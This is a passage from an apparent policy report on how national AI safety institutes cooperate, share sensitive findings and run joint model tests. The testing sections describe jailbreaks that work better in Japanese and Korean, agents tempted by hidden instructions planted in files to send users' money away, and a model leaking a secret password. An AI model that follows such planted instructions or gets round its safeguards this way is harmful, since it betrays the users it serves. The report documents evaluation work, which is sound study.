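The documented results are modest. Senior Canadian officials visited Britain in July 2024 to learn about its supercomputers, according to the UK government, but under a separate memorandum on computing. Britain and Canada also joined their intelligence allies in June 2026 in urging organisations to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. When the two governments then renewed their partnership, after more than two years, they were still "exploring staff exchanges", according to Innovation, Science and Economic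 Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They no longer listed shared computing as a priority, and they did not include the planned memorandum among the earlier agreements they cited.

Some exchanges may have taken place without publicity, but governments renewing a partnership would probably have mentioned a successful secondment scheme. Timing may partly explain the slow start. When Britain offered exchanges in May 2024, Canada had not yet announced the details of its institute, so it had hardly any staff to exchange.

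Australia signed at a similarly early stage. Its institute was still "being established" in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The British announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology mentions staff exchanges, which the Australian overview omits. Neither document includes a named project, a budget or a deadline. It would be unfair to expect much after six months, but the documents also provide little basis for measuring success later.

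The breach of Medicare's portal, only weeks after the signing, illustrates another limit. An institute can warn its partner only about what it knows, so an agreement between two institutes does not help if a developer reports an accident to neither.

Public records probably understate how much institutes work together. Testers who compare notes by telephone leave no public record, and institutes have good reasons to keep quiet about joint work on dangerous capabilities. But ministers like to announce successes, so a long silence about a promised scheme is at least weak evidence that it has stalled.

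### Why partners gather around one institute

Eleven countries with institutes, including Britain and the United States, could sign 55 agreements if every pair wanted one. They would need only ten if each of the others signed with Britain alone. A new institute with a few officials can't maintain ten partnerships, so it starts with the one that offers the most.

Britain's institute is the obvious partner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Inspect becomes more attractive as more institutes adopt it, because they can rerun each other's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think Britain can act as an honest broker, since its institute belongs to neither of the two AI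 superpowers.

When the British institute loses access to the latest models, partners that rely on its findings also have to wait for information about them. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, and it regained access only after 17 days. A second agreement would not help a partner during such a gap if the other institute also gets its information from the British one.

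A loss of staff would do slower damage. Partners could keep using Inspect, because its code is public, but they would have fewer people to ask when a test gave a strange result, and updates might stop as models changed. The institute would also have to choose between its own tests and its partners' requests. If ten partnerships each took one full-time specialist's time, together they would use a tenth of a technical staff of 100, but a fifth of a staff of 50. The institute would probably cut its work for partners first, because it answers to British ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching even the current technical staff, and would rather the institute left some jobs, such as funding research, to others.

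Partners can protect themselves by also working with one another, as Australia and Canada have agreed to do. Their memorandum builds on earlier joint research into deepfakes and other synthetic content, which they can study without access to unreleased models. They would still need a leading state's help to test the most capable systems.

### Rating the risks of joint research

Governments that want to go beyond deepfakes have to decide which research they can safely share. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues tackled this in 2025 for the hardest case, that of hostile governments, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

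Coordination can be defined as acknowledging common views or pursuing common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both. When 27 nations and the EU endorsed a statement on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, they were coordinating, whereas the British and American institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. By this definition, much of the work on common standards that Britain and Canada plan is coordination. Staff exchanges and joint tests are collaboration, and are much more likely to expose each side's secrets to the other.

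Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint research. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It might expose secrets about other strategic technology, as when researchers need details of a country's power grid to estimate what an AI-assisted attack could do to it. It might also give someone the opportunity to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They rate these risks as minimal to moderate across four areas of research.

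| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

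Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or the computers it runs on. They suit this kind of cooperation because the parties can decide in advance exactly what they will check. For example, an inspector can confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset without learning everything else about the model. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Some practical risks remain. An inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a government that helps build a checking device could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

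Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or agreed steps for judging a company's safety plan, suit cooperation even better. Writing one is mostly a matter of organising what the governments involved already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems. The main danger is political. Governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, and bargaining can reduce a protocol's scientific quality.

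Infrastructure is riskier to share because people can use it for many purposes. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Testing software such as Inspect is less risky, since governments can share it without revealing much about their own systems.

Evaluations are risky to share partly because techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve a product. For example, researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their models. Tests for biological or cyber risks also contain specialist knowledge that could help an attacker, while tests for bias or false statements usually don't.

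Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they do not advise against the other two. They compared the risks of each area and left the benefits for later work, so a government cannot use their ratings alone to decide where to begin.

### Which risks remain between friends

Friendly relations between two countries do not reduce the first risk, that a joint project will discover a technique that makes all models more capable. Such a technique would be no less dangerous if Britain and Canada discovered it together. They would still have to decide whether to pursue the research at all, just as each would alone.

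The second risk is smaller because the UK has little reason to fear a stronger Canada. Some commercial rivalry remains. An American developer may object if its best methods reach a government that funds computing capacity for the developer's competitors, and can respond by giving testers less access.

Deliberate harm also becomes much less likely, though intruders in a partner institute's network may still be able to alter code that it shares.

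Weak information security is the main remaining risk between friendly states, and it grows with each additional recipient. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a spy has a 1 per cent chance per year of stealing a file from the leading institute and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it from a partner. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the chance of theft from one holder. The total is about 11 per cent with one partner and about 42 per cent with five. If better security cut the chance of theft from each of the five partners to 2 per cent, the total would fall to about 11 per cent. A leader might therefore sensibly pay for its partners' security before sending them anything valuable.

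The leading institute can also keep sensitive results on its own premises, where a visiting researcher can read them or run a test and leave without a copy. Staff exchanges are therefore useful for security as well as training. However, the visitor needs a security clearance and may face nationality rules like the American ones of June 2026, which would have excluded both British and Canadian staff. The partner also cannot repeat the test after the visitor returns. Bucknall and colleagues mention another possibility, secure computing environments in which people can run a test without seeing the confidential data inside. When they wrote, these environments had reached the stage of early demonstrations.

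Friendly states may well rank the four areas differently from rivals once they weigh benefits as well as risks. A partner that cannot test frontier models probably wants help with evaluations most of all, although this is one of the riskier areas. Rivals can write protocols together safely because both sides already know the contents, whereas a new institute may learn a great deal from them. This is an advantage if the more capable state is friendly, and it makes protocols a good first project.

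Verification could be even more useful to such a partner. A verifiable audit lets outsiders confirm the reported results, so a partner could check that a particular model received a particular score without having the model or seeing secret test questions. It would still need someone who could judge the quality of the test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name verification as one of the larger research bets that the British institute could make, and the institute could make progress on it even while developers withheld their newest models.

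### Selective disclosure and intelligence channels

When a result is too dangerous to publish in full but too useful to withhold, an institute can use selective disclosure. It publishes its main finding, as much of its method as it safely can, and advice on what to do. It shares the details that would help an attacker only with the people who need them to repair a system or check the finding.

Publishing most results suits the Canadian institute, whose mandate includes transparent evaluations of models, and it would suit most small institutes. Outside researchers can find mistakes that a small staff has missed, and friendly states can use the work without negotiating for it. The institute also has fewer secrets to guard, which matters a good deal when a leading state is deciding whether to trust it with more.

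Deciding what to withhold is difficult. Sometimes attackers can work out where to look just from learning that a weakness exists. Readers also cannot check what an institute withholds, so they have to trust its judgement. A sensible default would be to publish unless someone can explain how a specific detail would help an attacker, and to review each decision to withhold after a fixed time, since a repaired flaw needs less protection.

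Britain and Canada plan to share the withheld part through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared secrets for decades. These agencies already have secure networks, cleared staff and common rules for handling reports, none of which a young AI institute could build quickly. Their channels can also carry classified material, which ordinary memoranda may exclude, as the one between Australia and Canada does.

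These channels connect intelligence and cyber agencies, though, and may not include an AI institute. An agency can receive a warning about a model and be unable to show it to the institute's testers, who might be the people best able to understand it. A hospital or bank at risk is even less likely to see the warning. Governments can reduce the problem by giving a few institute staff security clearances and by asking the country that produced a report for a version that others can read.

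France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya are outside the Five Eyes. A friendly government may still brief any of them privately, but it decides this case by case. Otherwise they get the public version, usually a general warning and advice on what to do. They lose less if they can act on the advice without knowing the reason for it.

### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

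A recent discovery tests these arrangements. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

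The US government had known for some time. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that developers and the Trump administration began private talks in the summer, which stayed secret for months. The companies told both the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, and the US centre. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the research, which would also have been a reason to tell few people. The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December.

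Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the next day that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He could therefore confirm that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use, though he would not name them. His remarks do not make clear when the Americans told Britain or whether the AI Security Institute knew. He spoke only for Britain, so it is also unclear what Canada, Australia or New Zealand heard.

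It is less clear what Germany knew. Its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also urged a prompt move to post-quantum cryptography on 3 December. Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026) reports that the agency was responding to recent publications by AI companies and American security agencies. Arab News' *Germany's cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* reports that the BSI saw no immediate, widespread threat "based on available information", but could not rule out that existing methods might fail in the foreseeable future. An agency that had only the public statements would write this way, but so might one that knew more and had promised to keep it secret, so the wording does not prove that Washington left Germany out.

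At least one private company outside the two laboratories knew more than the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, wrote "we were briefed on something" and called it a big deal, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). Prince did not say who had briefed the company. Telling such a company early makes practical sense because it can protect many users at once. But a friendly government may then know less than a foreign company does about a threat to its own citizens.

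Private information helped Britain interpret a confusing public message. The NSA called the threat "significant", but a second statement from the NSA and two other American bodies described it as neither immediate nor widespread. The National reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reports that the British government endorsed both descriptions. Britain's cyber agency kept its existing timetable, which ends in 2035. By contrast, the BSI said that countries might have to shorten their timetables considerably if AI models kept improving quickly (Rinke, 2026, *BSI fordert raschen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*).

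In this case, a state outside the channels could still take the most important step, ordering the move to new encryption, without knowing which algorithm was weak, because the recommended remedy was public and the same for everyone. But it lacked the information to decide which systems to move first, and it may have lost time. Spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, so every month of delay gives them more to store. The public warning would have been much less useful if the flaw had been in one product and only the developer and a few agencies had known what to repair.

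## Joint testing in the international network of institutes

The Network's ten members test models together and publish their methods. This work is less sensitive than intelligence sharing, which is limited to a few governments that trust one another. Most of the models tested have been open-weight, so a government could take part without a security clearance or a special agreement with a developer.

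### From Seoul in 2024 to Seoul in 2026

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, called for institutes whose work would be complementary and interoperable. According to CSIS, the statement listed activities that members "may" pursue, such as coordinating research and developing evaluations together, but set no specific goals. Germany and Italy signed it but, as Adan and colleagues point out, take part only through the EU. In September the United States announced Kenya as the final founding member. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

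The Network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety" from its name and focused its work on the science of measurement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance, according to UK AISI's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members had finished the first guidance document by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026.

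The United States describes its role in more national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US centre with founding the Network. It says the centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests there. Britain therefore coordinates a group whose most powerful member openly treats measurement as part of a geopolitical contest. The science can still be sound, but the other members have a reason to check whose products a proposed method would favour.

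Between November 2024 and July 2025, members carried out three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cyberattacks) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, three of them open |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
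| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual ability | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; two cyber tests | 156 agent tasks per language on leaks and fraud; 119 cyber tasks |
| Scoring of safety answers | None | One judge model, then people | Two judge models, then people |

### November 2024: three teams, one model, different scores

The pilot test was a rehearsal, and the members knew that two of its tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. From October to November, experts from the three leading institutes met weekly and ran the same open-weight model on their own systems. They tested it with Britain's Inspect and with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore uses.

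In a test of school maths problems, teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. After exchanging code and logs and reading the model's answers together, the teams found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. Once they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

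A new institute working alone could easily have published the first figure. A score of 89.9 per cent is plausible, so the institute would have had no reason to suspect an error. Independent replication is most useful in cases like this, and here it required no secret information.

The teams gave the same model a reading test but deliberately used different instructions. The test includes questions that the text does not answer, to catch models that invent things. The model scored 82.7 when the American team gave it detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. The gap of more than nine points came from how the teams prompted it.

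The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests, and they followed that advice in the next exercise.

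### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The members chose 699 English prompts from three existing collections. Some were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The members used machine translation and native speakers to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts, though for a few languages they translated only part of the set.

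Singapore ran the prompts through both models and gave the answers to a third model, the judge, which labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable and noted refusals. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and do nothing to enable harm. Each institute's own speakers then labelled the answers again. Where the judge and the speaker disagreed, the published figures used the speaker's label.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that people accepted, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. On privacy, however, results in English were worse than in some other languages.

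The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. For the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. The Korean team found 127 cases in which a jailbreak got genuinely different answers in Korean and English, and in 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean.

The exercise also compared the judge's ratings with people's. They differed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French, 6.7 in Korean, and 5 or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, because the judge often gave credit for the warning. In a French example, the judge recorded that an attack had failed even though the model had revealed the password it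 was instructed to keep secret, "Delta012". The model had told the user that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012".

An overall rate of disagreement can make a judge look better than it is, because most answers are harmless and easy to label. The Japanese team published a fuller breakdown for 400 answers from each model. People found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of them. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. The Japanese team thought this promising for a screening tool, but a safety screen should catch nearly everything dangerous, even if it raises some false alarms that people can clear later.

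The human labels were imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one of them sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

Local law could change the right answer. Canada's team labelled the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and one prompt tested whether a model would help someone copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so copying it there was legal and the model had no reason to refuse.

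A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cyberattacks, using an existing test called Cybench and a private French one. Britain ran about 130,000 attempts on the French test, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### July 2025: agents that send the money

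The third exercise switched from testing conversation to testing agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as email or a web browser. All the members except the United States are listed as participants, though the cyber tests used an American version of Cybench.

In the tests for leaks and fraud, every agent worked with simulated tools, so no money moved and no message reached anyone. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as obtaining a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to do the job and ignore the hidden instruction. In a third kind of task, an honest but careless user might ask the agent to post a list of messages that included a password.

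*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, open one 23 per cent. The best result for any one language was about 57 per cent. The February results were higher, at 85 and 74 per cent, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is not clean. The fall still suggests that a model that refuses to describe a fraud may help to commit one.

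Two judge models labelled every task. One model's labels differed from human labels on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other's on about 28 per cent, usually because the models were too lenient. For instance, the judges classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

A single run of 156 tasks cannot reliably show small differences in pass rates. If a model passes half of them, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way. The larger model's English pass rate also differs between the report's sections, at 57.1 per cent in Canada's, 59.5 in South Korea's and 60 in France's, perhaps because the teams treated unclear cases differently.

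A pass did not always mean that an agent was safe. The smaller model scored better in Farsi than in English on tests for leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, noticed that translated tools failed more often and concluded that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two further open models, giving each ten attempts at every task. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Rewording the agent's instructions, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt made no significant difference. One model did hit the text limit in 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench, but it was reaching the limit without getting closer to an answer.

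Faults in the tests may have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts on the easier test and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The report's statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make answers more random, and that Model F did not. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models. The shorter summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, makes the same mistake, so an institute that followed the advice without reading the analysis would tune the wrong model.

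### Kenya's part, from the tasks to the finding

Kenya had no established institute when it joined the Network. The contributor lists in the February and July reports seem to follow the order of countries, and both have the same four names in Kenya's position. These four people took part in nearly every stage of the July exercise.

Kenya began by writing ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. The rest of the tasks came from existing public collections. Kenya's ten made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks, and every other country used them too.

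The Kenyan team then translated the whole set into Kiswahili. Translating a tool is harder than translating a question, because if a name changes in the request but not in the simulated address book, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. The participants had to agree on which parts of the code a Kiswahili-speaking programmer would write in Kiswahili.

Singapore ran the tasks and returned a record of everything the agents had done, with a labelling guide. This time the judges' verdicts were on a separate sheet. The Kenyan annotators decided whether each agent had passed, answered in Kiswahili, made sense, invented anything or contradicted itself. They then compared their labels with the judges' and wrote the Kiswahili chapter of the report. Kenya also helped analyse the records of the cyber tests.

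Overall, the larger model passed 50.6 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one 19.9 per cent, both close to their averages. Comparing the Kenyan figures with the Japanese team's labels for the same tasks in English is more informative.

| Task | Larger model, English | Larger model, Kiswahili | Smaller model, English | Smaller model, Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for fraud (64 tasks) | 58% | 39% | 44% | 19% |
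| Open request for private information (29) | 31% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, fraud (13) | 31% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, private information (25) | 84% | 68% | 4% | 48% |
| Careless but honest user (25) | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

When a user openly asked for something harmful, the larger model refused about half the time in English but only a third of the time in Kiswahili. The smaller model's refusals fell from a third to about an eighth. Chance does not easily explain gaps this large, although different people did the labelling. The gaps don't show in the overall score because results were better in Kiswahili on some of the tasks with hidden instructions.

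The perfect Kiswahili score on 13 of those tasks is suspect, because the same model passed only about four of them in English. The model may not have understood the hidden instructions in Kiswahili, as the Canadian team suspected had happened in Farsi, or the two groups of annotators may have applied the rules differently. If it had passed only four in Kiswahili as well, its overall Kiswahili score would have been about 45 per cent.

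Kenya's most valuable contribution was probably judging the answers. The two judge models disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about 38 and 42 per cent of tasks, far above their averages. An institute in London or Singapore that relied on these judges would have badly misjudged the models' safety in Kiswahili. Kenyan annotators also noticed that the larger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. They asked for models that respect local expectations of privacy.

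Someone outside Kenya could have written the phishing tasks, and current models may judge Kiswahili much better than those of 2025 did. But checking for that improvement still requires people who know what counts as normal behaviour in a Kenyan bank or clinic.

### What the 2026 guidance recommends

After the July exercise, the members wrote down what they had learned. They agreed on eight general principles in San Diego, and in July 2026 they finished *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science). The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and score the answers with software. It first recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure before choosing a test.

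To keep results comparable, it recommends always scoring answers by the same criteria and with the same graders, because otherwise a difference between two models may come from the graders. How similar the prompts should be depends on what evaluators want to learn. If they want to know which model copes better with a particular prompt, they should give it to both. If they want to know what each model can do, they may need to write a different prompt for each, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. By this reasoning, none of the three scores on the pilot's reading test was wrong, but the American one was the best guide to the model's ability.

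Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities at the level the evaluation is meant to measure, often its best performance. An evaluator changes the instructions or settings, looks at the results and tries again. After many attempts, the prompt may fit the particular questions so closely that the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new ones. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent kept unseen until the final test.

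With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with five, tune with 145 and hold back 50. A score of 50 per cent on those 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so splitting a small test this way may make it too imprecise to compare similar models. However, the guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the groups usually matters more.

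Several other recommendations correspond to mistakes made in the joint tests. Evaluators should begin with small runs, keep complete logs, read the records of failures and report uncertainty. They should compare a judge model's judgments with people's on a representative sample. They should record whether the tested model's safeguards were on, and look for signs that it had detected that it was being tested. In July 2025, for instance, an agent agreed to invent a false identity while advising the user to use such "simulations" responsibly.

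The document does not cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave and how much a model helps a person to do harm. Only one of the three joint tests, the pilot, falls fully within its scope. The British institute expects the next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

The document also has no section on testing in other languages, although one of the eight principles is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. The smaller members had done most of the work on this subject.

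### French advice for small teams

Following all this advice takes time and staff, and the guidance leaves open which parts an evaluator with few resources should do first. A separate paper by INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, addresses this question. According to UK AISI, the paper advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform, and to know who will make it and which results would change the next step. A quick, light test can then show whether a longer one is worthwhile, and the report should state its limits.

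Suppose a health ministry with two testers must decide whether clinics may use a Kiswahili chatbot. It could ask the chatbot 30 realistic patient questions and have two nurses read every answer, without having to rank ten models on university physics. If several answers are dangerous, the ministry can refuse permission at once. If none is, it cannot yet declare the chatbot safe, because a chatbot that answers 5 per cent of questions dangerously has about a one in five chance of giving no dangerous answers in 30, but it would know that a larger test was worth paying for.

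This is probably the most useful advice in the Network's output for a partner state, because it ties the value of a test to a local decision. But an institute that runs only tests that bear on decisions its ministers are already making may miss a danger nobody has asked about, so it needs to keep a little time for exploration.

### Who decided what to test, and who used the answers

The tests had little chance of changing a developer's plans. The first two used models that were already public. The pilot report named its one model, but the February report on safeguards did not say which result belonged to which model, and the July report withheld the models' names. A ministry choosing a chatbot could not use either of the later reports to avoid the less safe model. The February summary also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was fit for release. The members'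 accounts of the exercises do not name any developer that repaired a flaw or any government that changed a decision as a result.

Anonymity let institutes discuss mistakes in their methods without starting a dispute with a company. It might have been better to tell developers about the flaws privately, give them time to respond and then publish the names. The members may have told developers privately without saying so.

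The institutes changed their own practice. In February 2025 they agreed on prompts for the cyber tests in advance, which avoided the repairs that the pilot had needed. In July they added a second judge model and separated its verdicts from the human labels.

Whether smaller members set the questions depends on the member. Singapore co-leads the Network's work on testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, and designed and ran the largest parts of two exercises. Japan helped lead one. France supplied a cyber test and tried an alternative set of instructions for the judges, and South Korea investigated how a model's size affected its safety. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the five open questions from San Diego. Canada's paper was about disclosure, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed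 to models* argues that tests should reflect the setting and users of a particular product.

Kenya had less influence over the design. Its work went beyond translation to writing tasks and interpreting results, but Singapore had largely drawn up the plan. The written guidance also relies on the institutes with the most staff, repeatedly referring readers to an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and to British publications. A fairer division of labour would let a member such as Kenya choose the subject of an exercise, perhaps fraud through mobile payments, and ask the better-equipped institutes to run it.

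A country can contribute to joint testing before it has an institute, as Australia did. It took part in the second and third exercises months before announcing one, and helped run the cyber tests in the third. It drew on the expertise of five outside bodies, including the national science agency's Data61 and a university institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that Australia used the same five bodies again in July.

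### What the change of name cost and saved

The new name may have helped to keep the United States in the Network. After leading the pilot, the American institute contributed only some analysis to the second exercise and was not among the listed participants in the third. It then hosted the San Diego meeting, where the members adopted the new name, and has since promoted the Network as a way to advance American aims. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Without the United States, the Network would have lost the host state of most leading developers and one of its most skilled testing bodies.

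The change did little harm to the network's daily work, since the members had concentrated on methods of measurement from the start, but it may do more in the long run. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. The Seoul Statement was about the science of AI safety, which includes making models safer and warning governments about them. A network for measurement can advise its members on how to obtain a reliable score, but it has less standing to warn them that the score is alarming.

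The 2026 guidance is also written for a different audience, outside evaluators who may work for private firms, and it presents their work as a way to support "trusted adoption". Governments with few testers could hire these firms and would benefit from better private testing, but it would not give them a forum to decide together how to respond to a bad result.

### Whether members should have different ranks

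The Network has few formal rules about who may join or how it makes decisions. Before its first meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed three ranks. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares. They would need strong cybersecurity and have to help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups and see selected material, but not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could join particular projects as observers.

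The plan also included a small secretariat. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent seats, and one to three other core members would join them on a rotating basis. Common funds could pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part.

Ranking members would let institutes share sensitive files without entrusting them to the least secure member. It would also let the Network grow without giving every newcomer a say in its decisions, and let it involve Chinese experts whom some members would not accept as equals. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that countries might resent a lower formal status than they expected.

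The greater danger is that the ranks would entrench today's inequality. Institutes learn to design evaluations by leading projects and working with detailed results, and the plan reserves both for institutes that can already design them. An associate would supply translations and labels, gain little design experience, and still not qualify for promotion years later. A strict reading of the entry rule might have made Australia an associate in July 2025, when it was helping to run the cyber tests.

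Much of this comes from using a single rank to decide three separate rights. Access to sensitive files should depend on security, which a partner state can improve with money and outside help. Leadership of a project should depend on knowledge of its subject, so that Kenya could lead an exercise on Kiswahili-language fraud without access to those files. A vote on what the Network studies need not depend on technical capacity, because a country that cannot test a model is still affected by its failures.

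## Getting access to unreleased models

The Network's members could test open-weight models without asking permission. A foreign institute can test a closed model before its launch only if the developer offers the model, the host state doesn't block the offer, and the institute can run its tests safely.

Developers keep closed models on their own machines, so they set most of the terms of access. They choose which version a tester gets and for how long, and they can limit what the tester publishes. The developer's home government can block access with an export order, which may cover people as well as destinations, or it can ask the company to wait. Such a request has no legal force, but a company that needs the government's goodwill will probably agree.

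Access and testing were disrupted several times in 2026. In June the US government barred all foreigners from two models. In July the British institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an accident during its own work. In September Anthropic launched a model that no organisation outside the United States had received beforehand, and it is still unclear whether the company or the government decided to withhold it.

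### What testers can learn at each level of access

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What the tester still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
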